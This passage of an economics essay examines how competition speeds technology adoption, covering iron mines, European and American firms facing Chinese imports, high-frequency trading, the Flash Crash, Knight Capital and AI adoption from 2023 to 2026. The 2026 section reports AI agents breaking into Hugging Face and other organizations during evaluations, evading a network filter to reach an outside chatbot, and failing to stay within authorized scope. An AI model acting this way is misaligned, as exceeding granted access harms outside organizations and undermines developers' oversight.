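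The threat of closure seems to have mattered more than competition in general. Owners had mothballed a quarter of Minnesota's mines and temporarily closed the rest while they considered shutting them for good. American steelmakers adopted much more new technology than American iron mines did in the 1980s, but their output per hour rose by only 63 percent, compared with 103 percent in the mines. Schmitz points out that nobody doubted the steel industry would survive in some form.

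A comparison between countries supports this. *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, by Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez, compares countries' iron mines after steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic but very little around the Pacific. Productivity typically rose by 50 to 100 percent where mines were in serious danger of closing, but little or not at all where they were safe. There was at least one exception: new managers at the Robe River mine in Australia abolished similar rules even though Australian mines were under little pressure.

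It is odd that the mines kept these rules for so long. Companies and unions divided the profits of a protected market (Greenwood and Weiss 2018, *Mining Surplus*), so the miners might have been taking part of their share as easier work. Schmitz objects that the rules also left expensive machines idle, which benefited nobody. He suggests that the groups involved may have been unable to agree on how to divide the savings from dropping the rules, or to trust each other to keep an agreement. Fear of closure can settle a dispute like that, but it helps less when a hospital doesn't yet know how to reorganize around AI.

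### Chinese imports and technology in Europe

Competition from China affected many more industries. In *Trade Induced Technical Change*, Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2015) studied firms in 12 European countries between 1996 and 2007. Over five-year periods, firms' patents, computers per worker and total factor productivity all grew faster in industries where China's share of imports grew faster. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, firms' patents rose by about 3.2 percent.

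Chinese exporters might have done well in industries where European technology was changing anyway, so Bloom and colleagues looked at textile and clothing quotas, which Europe removed after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The quotas, which governments had built up haphazardly since the 1950s, covered 77 percent of cotton fabrics but only 2 percent of wool fabrics. After the quotas ended, Chinese imports of the affected products rose by 240 percent on average, and the firms that lost the most protection improved their technology the most.

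Computers per worker is the best of the three measures for studying adoption, but a firm can also raise it by dismissing workers and keeping their computers, and Chinese competition did reduce employment. Bloom and colleagues report that their results hold after they allow for this, and that firms facing more Chinese competition also adopted more business software, such as databases. They estimate that China accounted for about 13.5 percent of the growth in computers per worker between 2000 and 2007. Roughly 10 of the 13.5 points came from firms that bought more computers, and the rest from less advanced firms shrinking or closing.

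The patent result is much less secure. In *Trade Induced Technological Change*, Campbell and Mau (2020) traced it largely to the original study's practice of adding one to every firm's patent count, which it did because many firms have no patents in a given year and zero has no logarithm. Among the textile firms most exposed to China, average patents fell from 0.72 per firm in 2000 to 0.042 in 2005, probably because many recent applications were still pending. Among less exposed firms, the average fell from 1.97 to 0.11. Both averages fell by 94 percent. But adding one changes the falls to 39 percent for the exposed firms and 63 percent for the others, which makes Chinese competition appear to have helped.

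One of the original study's checks should have avoided this problem, but Campbell and Mau found coding errors in it. In their corrected versions, the effect of Chinese competition on patents was either negative or too close to zero to distinguish from chance. In *A reply to Campbell and Mau*, Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021) answer that the criticism concerns only one of their nine results.

Campbell and Mau also write that the computer result would not have survived stricter controls for differences between industries. In a test of this kind in the original article, the estimate for computers was smaller but still about twice its standard error, just enough to be statistically significant. So there is fairly good evidence that competition made European firms adopt computers, but poor evidence that it made them invent more.

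### Fewer patents in America

In the United States, Chinese competition seems to have reduced invention. *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) matched American patents to publicly listed companies and used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth in imports that came from changes inside China. For each increase in Chinese imports equal to 1 percent of the American market for a company's products, the company's worldwide sales fell by about 0.8 percent and its research spending by about 1 percent. Its patents fell roughly in proportion to its sales.

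The upside-down U might explain why Europe looked different from America. Other researchers have found wider gaps between leading and lagging firms in America than in Europe, so more American firms may have been too far behind to compete. The firms that were initially less profitable reduced their patenting most, which fits this explanation. Autor and colleagues call it speculation, however, and if Campbell and Mau are right about European patents, the two regions may have differed little.

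The American companies cut their staff and capital as well as inventing less. A company in that position has little to spend on a costly reorganization, even though inventing less would not by itself stop it from adopting more technology invented elsewhere. The iron mines could double their productivity with very little investment because they did it by changing work rules. Competition is less likely to produce such gains when the change needs new software, cleaned-up records and months of training.

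### Why established firms wait

Changing methods usually disrupts work for a while, and a firm can lose sales in the meantime. Thomas Holmes, David Levine and James Schmitz (2012) argue that these "switchover losses" help explain why monopolists are slow to adopt new methods. Suppose two factories would each lose 100,000 sales while installing a system that will eventually save $500,000. One is protected from competition and makes $10 on each sale, so it would lose $1 million and should keep its old system. The other has close competitors and makes only $2 on each sale, so it would lose $200,000 and should switch.

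This theory fits the iron mines, which lost little by changing their methods when they had few orders. It fits the wartime aircraft plants less well, since Ilzetzki found that the busiest ones improved most. But the government was paying those plants' costs, and they couldn't meet their orders with the old methods. The example also assumes that customers come back. If a bank's new system locks people out of their accounts for a week, many may leave for good, so a bank with close competitors has more to lose by changing systems.

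Incumbents may also fail to see how much has to change. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) studied companies that made machines for printing circuit patterns onto silicon. The leading company repeatedly lost its position when a new generation of machines arrived, even though the new machines used mostly familiar parts. The parts were fitted together differently, which Henderson and Clark call architectural innovation. Canon, for example, redesigned how the parts worked together, but engineers at Kasper Instruments, an early leader, examined Canon's machine and concluded that it was a copy of their own. They were used to judging the parts one at a time. A hospital could similarly treat an AI scribe as a faster way of typing notes and never consider changing how appointments are run.

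Clayton Christensen argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that good incumbents often fail because they listen to their best customers. Seagate made 5.25-inch disk drives for desktop computers, and by 1985 its engineers had built prototypes of a smaller, 3.5-inch drive. Desktop makers wanted more storage than the small drives could yet provide, so Seagate shelved the prototypes. A new company, Conner Peripherals, sold small drives for portable computers and improved them until desktop makers wanted them too. Seagate didn't start selling its own until 1988, but it survived the delay and bought Conner in 1996.

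Mitsuru Igami tried to measure the reasons for such delays in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), using a model of disk drive makers' decisions between 1981 and 1998. He found that incumbents had a strong motive to get into small drives before entrants did, as Gilbert and Newbery would predict, and could develop them more cheaply. They still moved more slowly, and their reluctance to take sales from their own older drives explained at least 57 percent of the gap between them and the entrants. Arrow's replacement effect was therefore stronger than preemption in this industry. Igami had to infer this from the model because nobody could observe how an incumbent such as Seagate would have behaved without older drives to sell.

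The replacement effect should be small for an insurer that uses AI to process claims, because faster processing doesn't compete with anything the insurer sells. It should be much larger for a law firm that charges by the hour. An AI tool that halves the hours a job takes also halves what the firm can bill for it, so the firm may prefer to wait until a competitor starts offering fixed prices.

### New stores instead of better ones

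In American retailing, nearly all the growth in output per hour from 1987 to 1997 came from new stores replacing those that closed. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) found this by following individual stores in census records and separating the effect of replacement from the effects of stores improving and of business moving between stores that stayed open. Schmitz used much the same method on the iron mines and found that at least 73 percent of the growth came from mines improving.

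Many of the most productive new stores were branches of existing national chains, and many of the stores that closed were independent shops with low productivity. A chain such as Walmart could work out one good way to run a store, with barcode scanners and large central warehouses, and repeat it in hundreds of new buildings, so it seldom had to persuade the staff of an old store to change. Some of the measured gain may have come from reduced service, since output per hour doesn't count the help shop assistants used to give.

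Mines and stores probably differed so much because stores are far easier to open. A chain can build beside almost any main road, while a mine has to be where the ore is. Entrants also can't speed up adoption if they have to work the way incumbents do, and a new mine had to accept the same terms as the old ones. Schmitz notes that when Inland Steel opened one in Minnesota in the late 1970s, it had essentially the same union contract and paid the same taxes.

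### How long replacement takes

Replacement can be slow when incumbents never adopt AI. Suppose every entrant uses AI, no incumbent does, and each year the entrants take 5 percent of the sales that incumbents still have. After ten years, the entrants have about 40 percent of the market (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The table shows how long they take to reach half and nine tenths of the market at different rates.

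| Share of incumbents' remaining sales lost each year | Years until entrants have half the market | Years until they have nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 114 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 20% | 4 | 11 |

In a typical year, new firms make up nearly a tenth of all American firms but employ only 2 or 3 percent of workers, because most start very small. At 2 percent a year, replacing incumbents would be about as slow as the electrification of factories. The rate can be higher because successful entrants keep growing after their first year, but they need a large advantage to win 20 percent of the incumbents' remaining sales every year.

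Incumbents can also survive for a long time with outdated methods, as the owners of steam-powered factories did. They can accept lower profits for years before they close.

AI spreads much faster if the fear of being replaced also leads existing firms to adopt it. If entrants using AI take 5 percent of the remaining business each year, half the market will be using AI after 14 years. If another 5 percent of the old firms adopt AI each year to avoid being replaced, it will take 7 years.

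### Where entrants can't get in

New firms replace incumbents fastest when they need little money and no license, when they can copy a successful arrangement many times, and when customers can switch easily. Many software and online businesses meet these conditions, and electronic trading firms met most of them. An accounting firm built around AI could also grow quickly, at least in work that doesn't require a licensed accountant's signature.

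Hospitals are much better protected from competition. A new one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and about two thirds of American states require official permission to build or expand some kinds of medical facility. Existing hospitals can usually object. A new hospital that does open must follow the same licensing rules and deal with the same insurers, so it may end up in the same position as Inland's mine. Patients also find it hard to compare hospitals, and in an emergency they go to the closest one.

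An electric utility usually has a legal monopoly over the wires in its area. Regulators often set its prices according to its costs, so if it saves money by using AI, it may have to pass the savings on to customers at the next review. This gives managers little reason to risk a disruption. In government, nobody can open a competing tax office, and although voters can replace a minister, the new one inherits the same staff and computers.

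New entrants such as private clinics and telehealth companies can still compete for simple, profitable cases without building a hospital, and they can design their work around AI from the start. But this could leave hospitals with the most difficult patients and less money to treat them. Hospitals would then have more reason to reorganize but be less able to pay for it, much like the American manufacturers that cut their research when Chinese imports took their sales.

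## Automated trading, where competition did force fast adoption

Stock trading is the best civilian example of competition forcing an industry to automate quickly. In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. Within about a decade, computers had taken over nearly all of that work, and the firms that ran them were competing to trade millionths of a second faster than each other.

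High-frequency trading is buying and selling by programs that react to new prices in far less than a second. Firms that do this usually make a tiny profit on each trade and rarely hold shares overnight.

### Why the fastest trader takes the whole prize

Some traders, called market makers, post standing offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. They earn the difference, called the spread. Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index at $100.01 each. The price of futures contracts on the same index then jumps in Chicago, and everyone watching can work out that the fund is now worth $100.05. Whoever buys the 1,000 shares at the old price makes $40.

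The market maker sees the same jump and tries to cancel the offer. But the exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so a trader who comes second by a millionth of a second gets nothing. If the market maker is one of ten equally fast firms, it will cancel in time only one time in ten. It has to recover the losses from ordinary investors by charging a wider spread. Economists call trading against these outdated offers latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives.

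### How new rules opened the race

Exchanges could have automated much earlier. Toronto's stock exchange introduced computerized trading in 1977, and by the late 1990s electronic markets had taken much of the trading in Nasdaq-listed shares. The New York Stock Exchange still relied on its floor, and the rules protected it. Other markets were not supposed to trade its shares at a worse price than the floor offered, even though the floor might take many seconds to respond to an order.

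In 2001 American exchanges stopped pricing shares in sixteenths of a dollar and began using cents, which cut the smallest possible spread from 6.25 cents to 1 cent. A cent a share was hardly enough for a human trader to live on, but a program could earn it thousands of times a day. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Regulation NMS, and it phased in the rules by 2007. The rules protected a posted price only if a computer could trade on it immediately. The New York Stock Exchange had to automate, because otherwise other markets could ignore its prices.

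By the SEC's count, the New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79 percent in January 2005 to 25 percent in October 2009. The average time to carry out a small order there fell from about ten seconds to less than one. Industry estimates put high-frequency firms at roughly a fifth of American share trading in 2005 and around 60 percent in 2009, though the figure depends on which firms count as high-frequency.

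The firms also spent heavily on communications. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) describes a cable between New York and Chicago that Spread Networks finished in 2010 at a cost of about $300 million. Older cables followed railroads and went around mountains. The new one ran nearly straight and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. One industry observer said that anyone trading in both markets "has to be on this line, or they're dead". Within three years, microwave links had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete.

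Automated trading fits the claim that rivals must match an early adopter or lose about as closely as any real case does. But computerized exchanges were already about 30 years old when regulators removed the trading floor's protection and allowed the competition to begin. The change took about as long as is usual for a new technology if counted from 1977, but about four years if counted from 2005.

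### What the racers won

As firms competed, they closed price gaps much sooner, but the typical profit per gap did not fall. Budish and colleagues studied the pair in the example above, the Chicago futures and the New York fund, from 2005 to 2011. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the typical profit per gap stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 on one futures contract. There were about a thousand such opportunities a day, together worth some $75 million a year.

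The profit didn't shrink, because it depends on how far the futures price jumps. A faster cable changes which firm collects the profit but doesn't make the jumps smaller. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market turbulence. In Budish and colleagues' model, all the firms would be better off if they agreed not to spend money on speed, but each would gain by breaking the agreement.

Ordinary market data omits the losers of a race because their failed orders produce no trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) captured these orders by using every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies over nine weeks in 2015. It found an average of 537 races a day for each of the top 100 companies, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a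 second. In about 4 percent of races, the exchange's computers processed the winner's message first even though it had arrived slightly later.

The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money a second later. But races made up 22 percent of trading in the top 100 companies, and six firms won 82 percent of them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage costs investors about half a penny for every £100 they trade, and that ending it would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent. They estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide. They extrapolated that figure from one exchange in one autumn, so it is much less certain than the London numbers.

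Automation made trading cheaper overall, but most of the improvement came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before anyone laid the straight cable to Chicago. The later speed gains cost hundreds of millions of dollars and probably did little for investors. An industry that adopts a technology quickly under pressure may therefore keep investing in it well past the point where it is useful to customers.

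### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, with markets already nervous about Greek government debt, American share prices fell sharply and recovered in well under an hour. The main indexes were already down over 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent in minutes, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the investor as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. Its program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the target for the next minute was 9,000.

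High-frequency firms bought many of these contracts and then tried to get rid of them, often by selling to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program could not distinguish this trading from real demand, so it sold faster as volume rose, even while actual buyers were disappearing.

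The futures price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Terrence Duffy (2010), chairman of CME Group, which ran the futures exchange. That triggered an automatic five-second pause. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders, and the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

Individual shares kept falling for a while because many automated firms had switched off their programs. Some shares sold for a penny each to market makers, who had posted those offers only to satisfy a rule and never expected anyone to accept them. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

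High-frequency firms did not start the crash. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, says in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". In 2016 a London trader pleaded guilty to placing large fake orders that day. The case matters for AI because several programs, each doing roughly what its owner intended, produced a result that none of the owners wanted. No firm could have found this problem by testing only its own program.

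### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. In the summer of 2012 it prepared to join a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which the SEC approved on 3 July for a 1 August start. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

Knight's order-sending software still contained an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The function broke large orders into small ones and used a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005 programmers moved the counter and did not retest the function. For the new program, Knight reused the signal that had once switched the old function on, and planned to delete the old code. A technician missed one of the firm's eight servers when installing the new software, and nobody checked the work.

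On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old function. The emails were not designed as alarms, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began filling customers' orders repeatedly because it could not detect that they were complete. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which made those servers run the old code too.

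In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades. Knight was left holding billions of dollars of unwanted shares and lost over $460 million. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued it, and the year after the loss it merged with Getco, a high-frequency trading firm.

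The race isn't clearly to blame for this, since the SEC did not say in its order that Knight was in a hurry. Knight wanted to be ready on the first day, and the final approval had come only four weeks before, but a second technician could have checked eight servers in an afternoon. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk went on using test data after a drill, much as NORAD had done with its missile warnings in 1979. Knight fixed that fault but didn't look for others like it.

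Knight's failure is awkward for both sides of the argument about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want adopters to bear the cost of their own mistakes, but Knight bore most of the cost of this one, and the prospect of ruin had not made it careful. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they also argue that people are good at building narrow automatic tools for tasks that need superhuman speed, and at keeping control of the whole system. Knight's managers watched the unwanted shares pile up on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the firm's limits, ran late when trading was heavy, and wasn't connected to the software sending the orders.

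### Rules that came after the harm

Five weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading for five minutes if a price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Market-wide breakers had existed since the 1980s, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them. From 2013 a new system also blocked trades too far from a share's recent average price, and regulators lowered the thresholds for stopping the whole market. The market-wide breakers stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

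The new circuit breakers have also caused problems. On 24 August 2015 they paused trading nearly 1,300 times, often in funds whose prices had already diverged from the value of the shares they held. The pauses made it harder for traders to bring the prices back in line.

Regulators also required checks before orders reach the market. Some brokers had been letting fast customers send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks, partly because checks take time. This is the clearest case in trading of competition leading firms to drop a precaution. The SEC proposed a ban in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, and adopted it that November. Knight's case was the first the SEC brought under the rule, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*. The firm had been breaking the rule for over a year.

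Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash as an example of how society can regulate a new danger when it appears. Critics can reply that the circuit breakers for individual shares came after the harm. Both points are right, but trading was unusually easy to repair. Regulators had a record of every order, and exchanges could cancel the worst trades, whereas a hospital can't undo the harm from a missed case of sepsis.

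The five-second pause in Chicago shows that a business can install a good safety device before a disaster. But CME Group was the only exchange trading that futures contract. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of its shares on 6 May, other exchanges could keep trading them. Such a precaution works much better when every exchange has to take it, which is why the rules for shares had to come from a regulator.

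None of these rules ended the race for speed. Budish and colleagues proposed ending it by replacing continuous trading with an auction every second or so. Orders that arrived within the same second would count as simultaneous, so traders who had seen the same news would have to compete on price. Being a millisecond faster would matter only for news in the last millisecond before an auction, so it would be worth about a thousandth as much. Budish and colleagues add that firms would have less reason to skip error checks to save time. American stock exchanges have not adopted the idea for ordinary trading, and Taiwan's exchange switched from frequent auctions to continuous trading in 2020.

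Official bodies now warn that AI could make some of these problems worse. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that more than half of recent patent applications for algorithmic trading involved AI, up from 19 percent in 2017, though patents are a poor measure of use. The IMF thought AI could make markets more efficient in normal times but more volatile in bad ones, and advised regulators to revisit their circuit breakers. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and act to cause it.

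### Which uses of AI resemble trading

Trading firms could adopt new programs quickly because they learned within seconds whether a program made money. The programs took in data and sent out messages, so firms did not have to rearrange their buildings to use them. The firms had few staff to retrain, and entrants such as Getco could take business from the trading floor without changing how floor traders worked. A firm that waited for more evidence lost the trade, because coming second earned nothing.

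Online advertising is very similar. Programs bid to show each ad while the page is loading, and advertisers soon learn whether anyone clicked. Computer security has some of the same features, because an attacker who finds a flaw before the defender repairs it may get everything. Programming is also digital and gives quick feedback, but a software company that ships a feature a month late can still sell it.

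An insurer's claims department meets fewer of these conditions. The work is digital, but a wrongly approved claim may not come to light for months, and customers won't all leave because a rival pays an hour sooner. Hospitals meet almost none of them. Like the New York Stock Exchange floor before 2005, they have rules that protect human work, and a government could change those rules just as suddenly. If it let an AI system sign off normal X-rays without a radiologist, reading an X-ray would become much cheaper almost at once, but the hospital might not learn for years which tumors the system had missed.

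## AI developers and their business customers under competition, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, competition has mostly sped up AI developers much more than their business customers. This is what we would expect, because developers can lose users quickly. A programmer who prefers a rival's new AI model can switch to it the same day. Companies that buy AI seldom face that kind of pressure. An insurer that uses last year's model, for example, still has its policyholders.

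### The chatbot race of early 2023

By 2021 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but didn't offer it to the public, partly because it worried about false and offensive answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard, and the next day Microsoft launched one in its search engine, Bing, using OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance.

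Google and Microsoft both had immediate problems with their chatbots. An advertisement for Google's Bard included a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced messages declaring its love for a New York Times reporter and urging him to leave his wife. Microsoft limited conversations to five questions within ten days of the launch. Google still opened Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

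Google had delayed largely out of caution, and a rival's product ended that delay. But Microsoft gained little in search by moving first, since Bing still handled less than 4 percent of the world's searches at the end of the year.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer that expects competitive pressure can promise in advance to resist it. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies more on safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

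Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts something similar, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A developer that promises to stop even if its rivals continue has the most to lose when the race is close, which is also when its promise would do the most to slow a dangerous project.

### Pauses after security breaches

Both companies nevertheless paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation that July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

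Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses delayed new models only briefly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers two days later.

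OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, linked the pause to an agent that had evaded a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

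OpenAI's shelved release is the best evidence of restraint under competition, because the company gave up a product before any customer had used it, while its rivals were still releasing theirs. But OpenAI had just had two months of embarrassing incidents and faced a Senate investigation over the Hugging Face breach. It may have concluded that another failure would hurt it more than a late release. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect companies to be more careful when they have to suffer the consequences of their own mistakes.

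Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. A company can admit evaluators without falling behind, so these actions are consistent with models in which developers slow down only if their rivals do too.

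Most of the restraint in 2026 therefore came after harm had occurred. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop some work for a few weeks without its rivals' agreement, though not that it would stop for a year. The simplest race models would not predict these short pauses.

### How many businesses use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of employers whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, points out that a firm might use AI only to automate customer service, which is different from needing it to make a product. Under the old question, the share of firms that reported using AI rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to about 10 percent in September 2025.

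The bureau then began to ask about AI in any business function, and the first survey with the new question gave a rate of 17.3 percent. That was nearly three quarters higher than the rate two months earlier, but much of the increase came from the new wording, so the two series are not directly comparable. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that tracks the census figures, gives 24.6 percent for the two weeks ending 4 October 2026.

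The wording changed again when an executive order led the Census Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", while reminding firms of the old name (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The rate was 24.2 percent in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0 percent in the second, which covered the two weeks to 1 November.

These figures give every firm equal weight, regardless of size. Willison calculated that in the surveys up to early October, AI use averaged 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3 percent among those with fewer than five. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment.

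Firms in that study expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months, and the rate was 21.8 percent by late July. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' plans had also been accurate in the first half of 2025. If competitors often surprised firms into adopting AI, actual use would tend to exceed plans. However, firms may have already considered their competitors when making those plans.

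In the latest survey, 25.3 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the national rate. The sector includes doctors' offices and child care, so this figure is a poor guide to AI use in hospitals. Still, it suggests that firms will try AI even without fierce competition.

Estimates of AI adoption based on purchases can be much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses had paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026. The data appear to come from customers of Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, so they probably don't represent American firms as a whole.

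### What firms do when they learn about their rivals

Firms in the same industry may adopt AI around the same time because it has become more useful to all of them, not because they fear each other. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing what some firms believe about their competitors. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with about 3,080 Italian firms in a Bank of Italy survey.

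The researchers first asked each firm to guess how many similar firms used AI or robots. They then told half of the firms, chosen at random, what share of firms of similar size in the same sector had adopted either technology or planned to by the end of 2024. The firms that were not told had guessed about 25 percentage points too low on average. The information raised the share of competitors that firms expected to use these technologies by 2027 from 19.3 to 27.4 percent.

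The share of firms planning to use robots themselves by 2027 rose from 37.6 to 44.3 percent. Plans to use AI hardly changed, with an estimated effect of 2.1 percentage points for predictive AI and slightly below zero for generative AI. These estimates were imprecise, and Cullen and colleagues could not rule out increases of about 7 points for predictive AI and 5 points for generative AI.

They offer two explanations for the difference. About half of the firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase. Most firms using AI were also still experimenting, while firms with robots tended to use them extensively, so matching a competitor's AI may have seemed less urgent. The treatment also combined AI and robots in one figure, so firms couldn't tell how many competitors had adopted AI.

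In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 3,316 firms in 12 European Union countries. They gave half the firms figures for investment in AI alone, both at home and in Germany, France and Italy. The informed firms planned to devote 10.13 percent of their investment to AI over the next year, compared with 8.33 percent for the others. This is fairly strong evidence that news about rivals can affect firms' plans for AI.

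A firm may follow its competitors because it fears falling behind, or because it infers from their choices that AI is more useful than it had thought. In the Italian experiment, the effect on plans for robots was no larger in more competitive markets, which suggests that learning from competitors played some part. In the European experiment, beliefs about domestic firms had a stronger effect where the domestic market was less concentrated, as would be expected if firms feared falling behind. Beliefs about foreign firms had no significant effect, so companies may not share their government's worry about a foreign rival. Both experiments measured intentions, and a firm that plans to spend money on AI may not learn to use it well.

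### Faster coding and slower review

AI should improve results soonest in programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes added to the main program, normally after colleagues have checked them. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

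Engineers reached the target in the tenth month. Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output barely changed when the boss announced the goal, but it rose by about 12 percent when a developer began using AI and kept growing with further use. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues attribute a rise in output of about 46 percent to AI, though the size of the effect depends on the method. The gain was 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12 percent, and statistically insignificant, in older ones. Factory owners also saw smaller gains when they put electric motors into buildings designed for steam.

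The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People commented on only 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39 percent, and much of the remaining human review was approval without comment. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected, that competition would turn human approval into a rubber stamp. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, so quality did not obviously collapse, but that measure can miss security flaws and code that is hard to maintain.

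Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. These are their estimates for developers using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents:

| Output | Multiple of output without AI |
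|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by treating AI output and human effort as poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version of their model shows how restrictive this is. Let *A* be the amount of code and *H* the human work of checking and releasing it, both equal to 1 at first and equally important. Finished output is then

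*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *H* stays at 1, doubling the code raises finished output by 21 percent, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 percent. Another AI tool for writing code would then add almost nothing to output, though better checking could still raise it a great deal.

The number of new apps also rose in three of the four online marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The apps may have been poor, or people may have needed longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies make for internal use, which may provide some of the benefits.

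### Use without much effect

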